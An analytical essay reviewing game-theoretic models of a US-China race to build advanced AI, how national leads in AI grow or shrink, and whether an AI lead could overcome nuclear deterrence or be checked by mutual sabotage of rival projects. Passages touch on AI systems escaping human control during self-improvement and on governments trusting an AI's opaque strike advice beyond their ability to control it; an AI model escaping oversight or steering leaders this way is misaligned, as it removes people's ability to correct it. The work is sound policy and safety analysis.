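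The fourth situation, Subversion, can occur only if one country is ahead. When Δ is 0.2 and C is 2, the frontrunner pauses and the laggard races. By racing, the laggard raises its chance of winning from 12% to 38%. The frontrunner accepts this because it still wins 62% of the time, and its pause cuts the chance of disaster from 15% to about 6%.

With a lead of this size, the countries also don't need to trust each other to pause. Both race if C is below 1.4, only the laggard races if C is between 1.4 and 3.6, and both pause if C is higher. Evenly matched countries pause without trust only if the catastrophe would be much worse. If one of them pauses alone, the chance of disaster falls only from 15% to 12.3%, because the rival that keeps racing will probably win.

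Restraint is also easier when there is less to gain from winning. If W is 0.5, so that a safe loss is worth half as much as a safe win, the thresholds for level countries fall to about 0.3 and 3.9.

When W is 1, a C of 1.6 means that the gap between being dominated and losing control is 1.6 times the gap between being dominated and winning safely. A government that regards extinction and domination as equally bad, like the one in *The Manhattan Trap*, has a C of 0. In this example, it would race against an evenly matched rival.

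### Whose AI would cause the disaster

One of Tan's own extensions largely explains the disagreement. Suppose that each country's AGI has a different chance of being safe and that the follower gets nothing from a safe win. The benefit of leading instead of following is then

π_self V − I + D(π_self − π_rival)

If both countries' AGI is equally safe, the last term is zero and the size of the disaster doesn't matter. If a country thinks its own AGI is safer, a worse disaster makes it more eager to go first. In the earlier example, a country that thinks its own AGI has a 50% chance of being safe and its rival's has a 40% chance would lower its preemption threshold from 2 to 1 when D is 5, and to 0 when D is 10. Tan calls this extra motive the saviour premium and says the heads of several AI companies, including Amodei, reason this way.

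By the same formula, a worse disaster would hold back a country that thinks its own AGI is the more dangerous one, though Tan doesn't discuss this case. With the two chances swapped, the country's threshold would rise from 5 when D is 10 to 27.5 when D is 100. A country that races against a paused rival in Roussel and colleagues' model is in this position, because its own AI has a 15% chance of causing a disaster and its rival's has none.

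*Is Recursive Self-Improvement Safe?* (Conitzer, 2026) gives a simpler version of the same disagreement. Two players each decide whether to let AI start designing its own successors. A player gains 1 by doing so, and each project adds an expected harm of r to each player. If r is above 1, holding back is better whatever the other player does. If two projects are instead no more dangerous than one, mutual restraint is still stable when r is above 1, but a player whose rival goes ahead does better by going ahead too, however large r is.

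Conitzer thinks the truth is probably somewhere in between. If a second project adds half as much harm as the first, a country whose rival is racing does best to hold back once r is above 2. If it adds a tenth as much, r has to be above 10. When a country's own restraint prevents only a small part of the danger, the catastrophe has to be much worse before the country will hold back alone.

How much risk a second project adds depends on where the risk comes from. If AI that improves itself always escapes control, or never does, two projects are as dangerous as one. If control fails because particular developers make mistakes, each project adds its own risk. American and Chinese companies use similar methods, so their mistakes seem likely to overlap, though not completely.

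*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models an intermediate case in which three companies each bear only part of the danger that their own speed adds. In one illustrative scenario, they pass through the most dangerous period of AI development in 18 months, with a 75% chance of catastrophe. Under a common limit on research, the period would last 69 months and the chance would fall to 4.1%. A company that adopted the limit alone would achieve much less, because its rivals would slow down only part of the way. The inputs are assumptions, some of them from another group's scenario, but the results illustrate how danger can influence a company's speed, though not nearly enough.

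### Whether the rival would go ahead

Tan compares leading with following and leaves out the possibility that both countries wait, though the equations allow for it. In the example with V at 6 and D at 10, a country gets −3 if it deploys, but loses nothing if neither does. It would therefore wait if it trusted its rival to wait, and a larger D would give it more reason to.

That restraint can break down if both countries expect AGI to become worth deploying eventually. Suppose they expect its value to reach 12, the survival threshold. Each will want to deploy just before then, because leading would be better than following. Each can foresee that the other will want to do this, so each will want to deploy slightly earlier still. The same reasoning applies at each earlier point until the value is only 2, where leading is no better than following.

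A worse catastrophe can prevent this. If D is 100, the survival threshold is 102, and if nobody expects AGI to become that valuable, there is no first date to pre-empt. Safety research reduces the danger but also weakens restraint here. If it raised π to 0.9, the survival threshold would fall from 102 to about 12, and deployment might become worthwhile.

A rival might also stop once it no longer has a competitor. In *Racing to Ruin*, Fudenberg and Koh assume that the danger comes from developing more advanced technology, so stopping ends it. Beyond a certain point, a company left alone in the race would rather stop, because further progress isn't worth the risk. As a result, if two companies can each see when the other stops, both stop by a definite point. In this model and in Fudenberg and Koh's *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, a company can reduce the shared danger by slowing or stopping,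 whereas Tan's follower can do nothing about it.

Fudenberg and Koh also find that restraint depends on trust. In a version of the *Racing to Ruin* model with delayed monitoring, each company worries that the other may be a type that never stops. If they think this is likely enough, both race until disaster strikes. At intermediate levels of trust, they might stop immediately or never stop. A severe catastrophe gives a sensible government a reason to stop, but the government must also believe that its rival is sensible.

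### A moratorium with a winner

Roussel and colleagues present their result as a case for a moratorium on superintelligence, but in their model someone always builds it. If both countries pause, one of them still wins, and its AI is certain to be safe. A country that pauses alone still has an 18% chance of beating an evenly matched rival that races. Pausing in this model is much closer to slow, perfectly safe development than to a ban.

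The results change if a paused country can't build superintelligence and a country that races alone certainly does. Suppose that W is 1 and that both countries get 0 if neither builds it. Racing alone is then worth 0.85 − 0.15C, so a mutual halt is stable only if C is at least 5.7, compared with 1.6 in the original model. If both governments were content enough with the present situation to value it at 0.5, the minimum would be 2.3.

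A country whose rival races would now get −0.15C by halting and 0.425 − 0.15C by racing. C cancels out, as it does in Tan's model, so no catastrophe is bad enough to make a country halt alone. The RAND model has the same feature. But a worse catastrophe still reduces the trust that a mutual halt requires. With C at 10, a country should halt if it thinks its rival is at least 40% likely to halt too. With C at 100, a 3% chance is enough.

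The treatment of uncertainty has a similar problem. Roussel and colleagues describe σ as uncertainty about whether superintelligence is possible, but somebody always wins in their model, so σ measures how much luck affects who wins. They find that a higher σ favours a pause: doubling it to 0.2 lowers the thresholds for level countries to 0.8 and 2.2. This shows that countries have less reason to race when speed gives them less of an advantage, not what they would do if they suspected that nobody could build superintelligence.

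### The assumed 15% risk

Roussel and colleagues choose 15% as the chance that a racing country loses control, a judgement that falls within the range of the survey estimates they cite in support. Median estimates of the chance of human extinction are often around 5%. In a survey of more than 2,700 researchers, between 38% and 51% saw at least a 10% chance of extremely bad outcomes. In an earlier survey, the estimated chance of bad or extremely bad outcomes was 31%.

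The larger problem is that the surveys measure how dangerous respondents think AI is, while the model depends on how much more dangerous a race is than a pause. If pausing still left a 10% risk, racing would add only 5 percentage points.

The risk also affects speed in the model, because a country that gives up more safety becomes faster. The table shows the two thresholds for level countries, with W = 1 and σ = 0.1. In the last column, racing gives the same speed advantage whatever the risk.

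| Risk if a country races | Thresholds when more risk means more speed | Thresholds when speed is fixed |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.9 and 5.2 | 6.8 and 32.1 |
| 15% | 1.6 and 8.9 | 1.6 and 8.9 |
| 30% | 0.6 and 21.3 | 0.3 and 3.1 |

A higher risk always makes mutual restraint easier to sustain. Whether it also encourages a country to pause alone depends on whether the extra risk comes with extra speed. If it does, a racing rival becomes harder to beat, and the threshold for pausing alone rises. If it doesn't, that threshold falls. The surveys can't settle this because they include no question about how much faster a careless project would be.

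### What a government would have to believe

Tan's model describes a government that thinks its rival will deploy AGI sooner or later, that the rival's AGI will be no safer than its own, that its own restraint won't make the rival more careful, and that coming second is worth almost nothing. Such a government could think extinction a hundred times worse than defeat and still race, as long as it thought extinction equally likely whoever went first. An article from the Lowy Institute says countries race because they consider guaranteed defeat worse than a probable catastrophe, but Tan's equations don't require that belief.

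In Roussel and colleagues' model, a government holds back only if it believes that its own haste is a substantial part of the danger and that a slower project would be safe. It also has to consider losing control much worse than being dominated. Under the paper's assumptions, a government that doesn't trust an equally advanced rival would halt only if it considered losing control nearly nine times as far below domination as a safe win is above it. Even very frightened leaders are unlikely to reason this way if they blame the danger mainly on the other country's carelessness.

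The two papers also predict different reactions to an accident. Tan expects a serious but survivable disaster to change little unless governments respond by changing the payoffs, for example through liability rules. If each country thought its own AI was safer, the accident could speed up the race. Roussel and colleagues think rising alarm brings a moratorium closer. They point to a 2023 open letter with over 30,000 signatures, opinion polls and new government safety institutes. This is fairly weak evidence about C, which compares the harm from a disaster with the value of a safe win, because news that AI is becoming more powerful could raise both.

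The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 is the closest so far to such an accident. According to Fudenberg and Koh, by the end of September several heads of American AI companies had supported slowing down, and more than 1,300 computer scientists had signed a letter urging the US government to back international work on the tools needed to do so. Six companies also signed a White House accord on safety controls and audits. Gan points out that the accord does not limit how fast they develop AI, so each company gains as much from speeding up as before.

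## Whether an early lead grows or shrinks

Most of the models above assume that the gap between two countries is fixed or that they start level. A real lead can grow until the rival cannot catch up, or disappear before the leader has used it, so a country that wants to dominate needs a lead that lasts.

### Months behind and capability behind

People usually measure a lead by how many months ago the leader had what the follower has now. But the gap in capability also depends on how fast AI is improving. If a follower stays six months behind and AI capability doubles once a year, the leader's AI is about 1.4 times as capable as the follower's. If capability doubles every two months, it doubles three times in those six months, so the leader's AI is eight times as capable.

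When AI progress speeds up, a follower can stay the same number of months behind the leader and still fall further behind in what its AI can do. The gap in capability shrinks if progress slows, even if the time lag stays the same.

### What makes a lead grow

The best-known reason to expect a growing lead is the feedback loop in which AI speeds up AI research. More computing power strengthens this loop because, once AI systems do much of the research, the number of "researchers" a country has depends on how many copies it can run. Ten times as many chips could then mean ten times as many researchers. *Keeping up with the GPTs* (2026), an essay from Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, describes the gains from this feedback loop as noticeable at most so far. It predicts that they will become important within a few years and says they could then widen the gap in capability even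 if the gap in chips stayed the same.

Chips already help the leader in more ordinary ways. AI companies use most of their computing power for experiments, and a company with more of it can test more ideas. Some inventions also bring larger gains at a larger scale, including the transformer, the design behind modern language models.

A better model attracts customers and investors, whose money helps buy the computing power for the next one. According to a November summary in Epoch AI's *Our latest work*, Anthropic spent nearly $10 billion on computing and infrastructure in the third quarter of 2026, compared with $433 million in all of 2023. Its spending is growing about fourfold a year and OpenAI's about threefold. A rival without similar revenue would need money from a government or very patient investors to keep up.

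### What makes a lead shrink

Following costs less than leading because the leader pays for the ideas that fail. Followers can also use better methods than the leader had at the same stage. Cunningham, Althoff and colleagues (2026) note in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* that better algorithms had cut the training time needed to match GPT-2, a language model from 2019, by a factor of 700 by 2026.

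Followers can learn how to do something from published research, and they can at least learn what is possible from a new product. A small academic team came close to reproducing AlphaFold 2, Google DeepMind's system for predicting protein structures, within seven months of its release. Several companies also built reasoning models within months of OpenAI's first one. But Epoch AI points out that leaders can learn from followers too, since American companies can read Chinese papers. Even a company that understood a new method immediately might need three months to train a model with it, and the leader would keep making progress in the meantime.

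A follower can also use distillation, which means training its own model on the leader's outputs. When developers used DeepSeek-R1, a Chinese reasoning model, to train a smaller model, the copy scored 94.3% on a mathematics test, compared with 97.3% for the original. The smallest copy scored 28.9% on a harder test, compared with 79.8% for the original. Epoch AI guesses, with low confidence, that distillation lets a company match broad capabilities with several times less computing power, but not ten times less. Distillation works best on narrow skills, and only if the leader lets people use its best models.

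Theft could bring a follower much closer to the leader. Recorded Future (2025), a security company, considers it almost certain that China will keep using economic espionage and recruiting foreign talent, but this forecast doesn't measure how much has been stolen. A follower that stole a model's weights would have the finished model, but it would still have to train one if it stole only research notes. Either way, it would need chips to run the model, and the leader would still have its own researchers.

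Open release lets anyone download a model's weights. At the moment it mostly helps laggards catch up with other laggards, because the leading American models are closed. If an American company released its best model openly, China could use it the same day.

Copying also can't take a follower past the leader. But it can save money for original research, and a follower that makes its own breakthrough might then overtake the leader. Epoch AI thinks companies with far more computing power are more likely to make such breakthroughs, but it doesn't rule out a surprise.

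### How far behind China is

On the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score, every leading model since 2023 has been American. Epoch AI estimated how far Chinese models lag using data up to late 2025. More recent measurements mostly compare open models with closed ones, which is a fairly good substitute because nearly all the leading Chinese models are open. Britain's AI Security Institute tested two of them on hacking tasks in July 2026 and reported the results in *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* has the newest figure.

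| Source and period | Comparison | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| Epoch AI, 2023 to late 2025 | Chinese and American models, general capability | 7 months on average, ranging from 4 to 14 |
| Epoch AI, January to May 2026 | Best open and closed models, general capability | 4 months on average, or 6 on a stricter test |
| AISI, July 2026 | Two Chinese open models and leading closed models, hacking | 4 to 7 months |
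| Epoch AI, October 2026 | The Chinese open model GLM-5.3 and leading closed models, hacking | 6 to 7 months |

The four-month figure comes from a lenient test. Epoch AI counts an open model as having caught up with an older closed one if the closed one isn't significantly better, given the uncertainty in the scores. If the open model must score higher, the lag is six months. The average gap was 8 points, about the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5. With a six-month lag, that gap implies that the leaders improve by 16 points a year. If they improved twice as fast and the lag stayed the same, the gap would double to 16 points.

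These figures probably understate the gap. Open models tend to do worse on private tests than on public ones, perhaps because their developers concentrate on the public ones. *How far behind are open models*, an analysis on LessWrong, finds that public benchmarks understate the lag by almost a factor of two, so a measured lag of six months would really be nearly a year. American companies also don't always release their most capable models, so outsiders can't measure the full lead.

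The trend is unclear. AISI found a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025, so its later result suggests that China was catching up at hacking. But over roughly the same time, the lag on Epoch AI's general measure grew from three months to four. AISI also warned that its result couldn't be used to predict whether open models would match Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, two American models from April 2026 that had made some of the largest jumps AISI had seen. The Decoder reports that Kimi K3, a newer Chinese model, beat the best model in AISI's July test but remained far behind the leading American models at attacking software.

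The size of the lead also depends on the kind of task. GLM-5.2, the stronger of the two models AISI tested, matched a four-month-old American model on short exercises. In a simulated 32-step attack on a company's network, it got only as far as a model nearly seven months older. AISI treats the longer test as weaker evidence because it has fewer such tests, but AI would need to do long, independent work to take over research.

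At advertised prices, DeepSeek V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and the comparable American model cost $12.50, counting only tasks that both models always solved. A country whose models are half a year behind but cheap enough to use everywhere might not feel that it is losing.

### Computing power and export controls

The gap in chips is much wider than the gap in models. Kahl loosely estimates that the United States has about seven times as much AI computing power as China, though nobody outside China can be very sure how much China has. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* argues that Washington can't know how China uses computing power without requiring something like identity checks on customers.

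Analysts often measure computing capacity in "H100-equivalents", based on each chip's peak speed relative to Nvidia's H100. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger*, updated in November 2026, estimates that Huawei's data centre in Inner Mongolia has 81,000 H100-equivalents. That is about 7% of the capacity of the world's largest AI data centre, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee. Epoch AI expects the Huawei site to reach 141,000 by early 2028, still far below Colossus 2's current capacity.

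Chinese chipmakers start far behind. Epoch AI estimates that Nvidia will have 73 times as much usable high-bandwidth memory, a part that AI chips need, as Huawei in 2026, and 11 times as much in 2028. But Nvidia's advantage in computing power per unit of memory will grow from almost 3 times to 9 times. Nvidia would therefore produce roughly 200 times as much total computing power as Huawei in 2026 and 100 times as much in 2028. China's share of the world's computing power is larger than this gap implies because Chinese companies also buy, smuggle and rent foreign chips.

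Export controls are one reason for the gap. Since October 2022, the United States has restricted sales to China of advanced AI chips and the equipment for making them. Epoch AI thinks the equipment controls make it costlier for China to produce chips at the scale it needs, and that unreliable software makes Chinese chips less attractive to developers. But a single licensing decision could undo much of what the controls achieve. The Council on Foreign Relations calculates that if America sold China 3 million of Nvidia's H200 chips in 2026, they would provide more computing power than China could produce for itself until 2028 or 2029.

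Triolo argues in The Cairo Review that the controls have failed to stop China from building advanced models, citing DeepSeek's models of late 2024 and early 2025. He also says the controls have cost chip companies and their suppliers hundreds of billions of dollars, led China to restrict exports of critical minerals, and spurred Huawei to help rebuild China's chip industry. If that effort succeeds, the controls will have slowed China for some years and then left it less dependent on America.

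China lacks chips, yet its models are only about half a year behind American ones. In 2025, Anthropic spent more than ten times as much on computing as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined, but Zhipu made the model that came closest to the American ones in AISI's tests. Copying has apparently made up for much of the shortage. The chip controls may still have had an effect, because China might have drawn level without them, but nobody can observe that alternative. Epoch AI doesn't expect the gap in models to narrow much over the next two or three years, and is less sure about what happens after that.

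### How much AI speeds up AI research

Anthropic claims that its AI writes most of its code, and OpenAI has published a chart of how much its typical researcher spends on coding agents. That figure rose from almost nothing in February 2026 to roughly $600 a day by late August (chart reproduced in Willison, 2026). The chart shows that researchers use the agents heavily, but it doesn't measure how much faster the research goes.

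Results from outside tests are less impressive. METR, which measures what AI systems can do, based a test on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. Successive improvements had already made training 33 times faster. METR gave six AI models the record from March 2026 and let them spend up to $10,000 on improving it. According to The Decoder, they made only small contributions. The easy gains had already been made, but that is true of much research at the frontier. In November 2026, Epoch AI tried six models, including the two that top its index, on real tasks from its own work. None met the standard it expects of an employee.

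Cunningham and colleagues ask how strong the feedback would have to be to keep progress accelerating without any more people or chips. Their basic model has three quantities:

- *a* is the percentage change in the rate of new improvements when algorithms become 1% more efficient, leaving aside any help from better AI. It is usually well below 1, because the easy ideas go first.
- *b* is how much more capable the AI becomes, in percent, when its algorithms become 1% more efficient.
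- *c* is how much faster new improvements arrive, in percent, when the AI becomes 1% more capable.

Progress accelerates by itself if *a* + *bc* is greater than 1. Suppose *a* is 0.4, *b* is 0.5 and *c* is 1. The total is 0.9, so AI helps with its own improvement but the growth rate still falls over time. If AI became more useful to researchers and *c* rose to 1.4, the total would be 1.1 and the growth rate would rise. Even if AI research were fully automated, the growth rate might not rise, because the difficulty of finding new ideas could increase faster than AI's ability to find them.

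Using real data, Cunningham and colleagues estimate that each extra point on the Epoch Capabilities Index would have to make AI research at least 15% more productive for the loop to sustain itself. They roughly estimate the actual gain at 9% per point since the launch of coding agents, based on reports of how much AI helps engineers. On these figures the loop is not self-sustaining yet, but the effect seems to be growing. In a July note for METR (2026) about an earlier version of the paper, two of the team call the calibration "very loose" and say they can't rule out a long and rapid acceleration. Shortages of data or computing power might stop such an acceleration, but they don't find the evidence for either overwhelming.

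Governments might not notice when AI self-improvement becomes strong enough to compound. *Recursive Criticality of AI Self-Improvement (2026)* compares the strength of the feedback with the rate at which further progress gets harder, much as epidemiologists ask whether each infection causes more than one other. Small improvements can start to compound before anyone sees faster progress, and fast progress can have other causes.

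A lead could also grow long before the loop sustains itself. If each point on the index makes research 9% more productive, an eight-point lead makes the leader's research about twice as productive as a rival's, assuming the rival can't use the leader's models. The lead would then grow unless something offset that advantage. For example, the lead would stay the same if reproducing an advance took half as much research as discovering it. A steady lag is at least consistent with the measurements, in which China has neither caught up nor fallen hopelessly behind.

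### When a small lead becomes a large one

Rendall and colleagues, drawing on work by the research group Forethought, describe feedback loops in which AI improves its own software, the quality of AI chips, or the capacity to manufacture them. The software loop is the most likely to turn a small lead into a large one, because it needs no new factories and could run inside one company. Speeding up chip production would take longer and depend on suppliers in several countries. It might also suit China, which is strong in manufacturing.

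Forethought's William MacAskill and Fin Moorhouse think that a century of technological progress in a decade is likely if countries keep scaling up AI without agreeing to slow down. At ten times the usual pace, a country six months behind would lack advances that used to take five years.

A follower could fall far behind in capability during such an acceleration even if it stayed the same number of months behind the leader. Suppose the leader's capability starts at 1 and doubles in 12 months, then in 6 months, then in 3 months, then in 6 weeks. The follower goes through the same stages six months later.

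| Months since the start | Leader's capability | Follower's capability | Leader's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 2 | 1.4 | 1.4 times |
| 18 | 4 | 2 | 2 times |
| 21 | 8 | 2.8 | 2.8 times |
| 22.5 | 16 | 3.4 | 4.8 times |

The leader would do even better if the follower could no longer copy it, which gives the leader a reason to keep its newest models to itself. Doing so would prevent distillation and hide what had become possible, but the leader would lose some of the revenue that pays for chips. It wouldn't prevent theft, which would matter more than before. In the last row of the table, stealing the leader's model would take the follower from 3.4 to 16 at once, though the country with more chips could still run more copies.

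The acceleration might also end. If the leader's AI stopped improving at 16, the follower would reach 16 six months later, so the leader would have only those six months to make its advantage permanent.

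## Whether a leader could overpower a nuclear-armed rival, and whether the rival would strike first

A country that wanted to use a lead in AI to dominate a nuclear-armed rival would have to overcome the threat of nuclear retaliation. Most analysts think America and China both have second-strike capability, meaning enough of their nuclear forces would survive an attack to destroy the attacker's cities. If AI could take that capability away from one of them, the other could dominate it. But *The Manhattan Trap* warns that the more likely this looked, the more reason the threatened country would have to attack first.

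### Ways around nuclear deterrence

Hendrycks and colleagues distinguish two levels of military advantage that AI might bring. A country with "subnuclear dominance" could overwhelm its rivals in most respects but would still have to fear their nuclear weapons. For example, it might have far better drones, or a cyberweapon that could suddenly wreck another country's power grid and water supply. A country with a "strategic monopoly" could also ignore its rivals' nuclear deterrents. Only a strategic monopoly would be a decisive strategic advantage in Bostrom's sense.

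To gain a decisive advantage over a nuclear-armed rival, a country would have to destroy the rival's nuclear weapons, stop them from reaching their targets or prevent anyone from launching them. Submarines and truck-mounted missiles are hard to destroy because they move and hide, but AI might find them by combining data from huge numbers of sensors. AI might also design a missile defence that works against a large attack, which nobody has managed yet. Or it might break into the command systems that leaders use to order a launch, or feed those leaders false information.

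The political scientist James Fearon expects all of this to fail against a country that prepares for it. He argues this in a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a RAND collection by Kreps, Brundage and colleagues.

| Route | What the leader would have to do | How its rival could respond |
|---|---|---|
| Finding submarines and mobile missiles | Destroy all of them at about the same time | Add decoys, keep bombers in the air, bury spare weapons, move submarines into large lakes |
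| Missile defence | Stop every missile | Use missiles that change course unpredictably, or smuggle small bombs into the leader's cities |
| Cyberattack on command systems | Break in, and keep the systems disabled | Cut the systems off from outside networks and use printed codes |

A disarming strike has to work almost perfectly. Suppose a country keeps 200 nuclear weapons in separate places, and an attacker has a 99% chance of destroying each one. If the chances are independent, the attacker has only a 13% chance of destroying them all. Even with a 99.9% chance for each weapon, there is an 18% chance that at least one survives. Fearon adds that nobody could test such an attack in advance. Thousands of steps would have to go right the first time, so he doesn't see how even a very capable AI could reliably estimate the odds.

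A cyberattack is probably the most worrying route because, unlike the others, it might disable every weapon at once through a single flaw. Fearon replies that the victim could repair its command systems, so the attacker would still have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the repairs were finished. He accepts that an AI able to disable a rival's military networks while protecting those of its own side could greatly help a conventional attack, at least for a while.

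The countermeasures take time, and some would be dangerous. Nuclear bombs hidden in foreign cities could go off by accident or be stolen. Rendall and colleagues point out that a weaker country losing ground might let machines decide when to launch, and that the Soviet "dead hand" system is a precedent. Fearon also accepts that an arms race to restore deterrence would be risky. His argument is therefore a better reason to doubt that the leader would dominate than to think everyone would be safe.

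### Outgrowing everyone else

A country might also try to dominate without attacking anyone, by making its economy much larger than the rest of the world's. Forethought's *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025) assumes that AI and robots can do mental and physical work. A country could then invest its output in more AI and robots, which would produce more output, so its growth would speed up as its economy got bigger. The larger of two economies would therefore grow faster, and its lead would widen.

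In Forethought's simplest version, a country's output after *t* years is

Y(t) = Y₀ / (1 − kY₀t)

where Y₀ is its output at the start and k is the strength of the feedback. Suppose the world splits into two blocs that neither trade with nor copy each other. If k is 1/1,200, a bloc that starts with 60% of world output grows at 5% a year at first.

| Years | Leading bloc's output | Other bloc's output | Leading bloc's share |
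|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 60 | 40 | 60% |
| 10 | 120 | 60 | 67% |
| 15 | 240 | 80 | 75% |
| 18 | 600 | 100 | 86% |
| 19 | 1,200 | 109 | 92% |

The formula makes output infinite in year 20, so it can describe only a limited period of growth.

Trade makes the plan harder because America produces only about a quarter of world output. If it tried to do this alone, the countries that produce the rest could trade among themselves and outgrow it. Forethought concludes that a country or bloc would need more than half of world output at the start. America and its allies already have that much. America alone might reach that share if its lead in AI raised its share as dramatically as industrialisation raised Britain's, which would take it to about 70%.

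Forethought considers copying a more serious obstacle. American AI companies would compete to sell their services abroad, where most of the world's workers and factories are. An American AI might show a German company how to build better robots, for example, and Germany would then have both the robots and the knowledge to make them. To prevent this, Washington would have to block sales that made America richer. Forethought tentatively concludes that the leading country could probably outgrow the world, but only with a determined and well-coordinated effort to stop its technology from spreading. The most likely version is an extension of today's chip controls, with America and its allies outgrowing authoritarian countries.

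Space might make economic dominance permanent. Less than a billionth of the Sun's energy reaches the Earth, so a country that controlled the rest of the solar system could have vastly more energy than anyone else. Forethought is unsure whether a country with a modest lead on Earth could capture most of that energy.

Forethought deliberately leaves out the possibility that other countries would intervene by force. It also isn't clear that a giant economy could make a nuclear power obey. Fearon gives the example of North Korea, which has about 7% of America's population and a tiny economy. America still hasn't been able to overthrow the Kim government safely, or even make it give up its nuclear weapons programme. Fearon compares a conflict between nuclear powers to an auction in which each side bids by accepting a higher risk of nuclear war. A poor country can outbid a rich one if it cares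 more about the outcome, and a government usually cares a great deal about its own survival.

A country that produced 92% of the world's output could afford far more missile defence than anyone has now. But its rival could keep its existing bombs even as its share of the world economy shrank, and it would need to get only a few of them through. Economic growth seems more likely to give the leader leverage over trade, technology and smaller countries than control over a nuclear-armed rival.

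### Weapons nobody has thought of

Fearon's countermeasures work against threats that people can describe, but a superintelligence might invent something nobody has imagined. Hendrycks and colleagues include such "unknown unknowns" among the possible routes to a strategic monopoly, and suggest that a country with the only superintelligence might be as overwhelming to its rivals as the Spanish conquerors were to the Aztecs. Rendall and colleagues think that people speculating about whether superintelligence could defeat nuclear deterrence may be like gorillas wondering how humans could defeat them.

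Fearon objects that nobody can plan for an AI with unlimited powers. He admits he doesn't know what a country could do about an AI that could brainwash its leaders. But he thinks racing to build such an AI would make little sense, because nobody could trust even their own government with it. In his view, the rational policy would be to destroy all work on it everywhere.

He also describes limits that would apply to any AI. It couldn't break the laws of physics, or predict which way a general would attack if the general decided by tossing a coin in private. It couldn't know how a unique event such as a nuclear war would turn out. And even a brilliant weapon design would have to go through the slow production and adoption that Kahl describes, unless AI sped those up too.

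Neither side of this debate can prove its case. The possibility of unforeseen weapons is a good reason not to be certain that deterrence would survive, but it is little help in estimating how likely a strategic monopoly is. If the leader's AI recommended a disarming strike by a method that no human understood, the government would also have to risk its cities on the AI's assurance that the strike would work. A cautious government might refuse, and one that agreed would be trusting the AI more than seems compatible with keeping control of it.

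### America's nuclear monopoly

The closest precedent is the period from 1945 to August 1949, when America had the only atomic bombs. It could have destroyed Soviet cities without risking nuclear retaliation. Yet the Soviet Union brought communist governments to power across Eastern Europe and blockaded West Berlin in 1948 and 1949.

One reason is that America had few bombs at first and needed aircraft to deliver them, and the Soviet army might have overrun much of Western Europe in response. Another is that using the advantage would have meant starting an enormously brutal war. Hendrycks and colleagues note that even the philosopher Bertrand Russell, usually a pacifist, proposed preventive nuclear strikes on the Soviet Union. President Truman's government never launched any, and the monopoly ended when the Soviet Union tested its own bomb.

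This is one case, and an AI lead could be either harder or easier to use. China already has nuclear weapons, so it would be much harder to coerce than the Soviet Union was in 1945. But AI, unlike the atomic bomb, could help its owner invent the next weapon, so a country might use even a short monopoly to build defences or quietly sabotage its rival's programme. America's restraint in the 1940s suggests that governments may not use an advantage that requires mass killing, but it is weaker evidence about an advantage they could use without bloodshed.

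The case is also some evidence that preventive attack is unlikely. America had a motive and the means to bomb the Soviet nuclear programme but didn't. It also seriously considered crippling China's programme in the early 1960s but didn't do so. The Soviet Union had the most to fear from American success, but it had no realistic way to bomb American laboratories, so it relied on spies. A country that fell behind in AI today would have many more options.

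### Deterrence by sabotage

Hendrycks and colleagues think those options could prevent anyone from trying to dominate. They call the arrangement Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM), by analogy with mutual assured destruction, the threat of retaliation that restrained the nuclear powers in the Cold War. The argument runs as follows:

1. If a rival tries to build superintelligence, it endangers other countries whether it succeeds or fails. They face domination if it keeps control of the AI and possibly extinction if it doesn't.
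2. Other countries would therefore rather disable the project than wait to see what happens.
3. They can do so fairly easily, because AI projects are hard to protect.
4. Each government knows this, expects others to sabotage any bid for dominance, and so doesn't make one.

A government would start with espionage and then turn to covert sabotage. Its hackers might spoil a training run or make chips fail more often. If that didn't work, it could openly attack data centres or their power plants, first with cyberweapons and then with missiles. As a last resort, it could threaten targets unrelated to AI.

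Moving a data centre underground might protect it from missiles, but Hendrycks and colleagues estimate that construction would take three to five times as long and that total spending would reach several hundred billion dollars. Insiders and hackers could still damage the project, and a rival could attack it before it was finished.

Hendrycks and colleagues think sabotage already deters bids for dominance, but that governments should make the deterrence more reliable. In their view, governments should spell out how they would escalate, so that nobody mistakes a cyberattack on a data centre for the start of a wider war. They should also put large data centres far from cities and agree not to fortify them, much as the superpowers limited missile defences by treaty in 1972. Inspections could distinguish a dangerous project from an ordinary chatbot service. Hendrycks and colleagues want the standoff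 to buy time and give governments a reason to accept inspections, and don't expect it to last for decades.

MAIM is harder to operate than nuclear deterrence because a government has to recognise a dangerous project and sabotage it before it succeeds, rather than respond to an attack that everyone can see.

### Doubts about sabotage

RAND researchers Iskander Rehman, Karl Mueller and Michael Mazarr published an early critique of MAIM. One of them discusses MAIM again in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, which argues, for three reasons, that the threat to attack a rival's AI projects isn't credible. Neither America nor China could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's territory without using nuclear weapons. Neither is likely to know enough about the other's progress to justify starting a war. There is also no obvious time to attack, because AI improves step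 by step and no single step clearly marks the start of a bid for dominance.

Peter Wildeford and Oscar Delaney also criticised MAIM, in a reply called *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. David Abecassis of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which studies the risks of advanced AI, set out the changes MAIM would need in order to meet the conditions for deterrence. Rendall and colleagues, who cite both, say it is unclear whether cyberattacks could stop an AI project.

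*Superintelligence Strategy* anticipates several of these objections. Hendrycks and colleagues think missiles are probably unnecessary because hackers could do enough damage. Spies could learn a great deal by exploiting a flaw in researchers' phones or messaging software. Inspections could provide the information spies miss, and the threat of sabotage would give each side a reason to allow them.

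Those answers are only partly convincing. Hackers might slow a project down, but a well-funded country could start again from a saved copy. Hendrycks and colleagues also want both covert sabotage and deterrence, which are hard to combine. Deterrence requires each country to know that the other is willing and able to interfere, but covert sabotage works best if the victim blames bad luck, and then the victim learns nothing about what its rival will tolerate.

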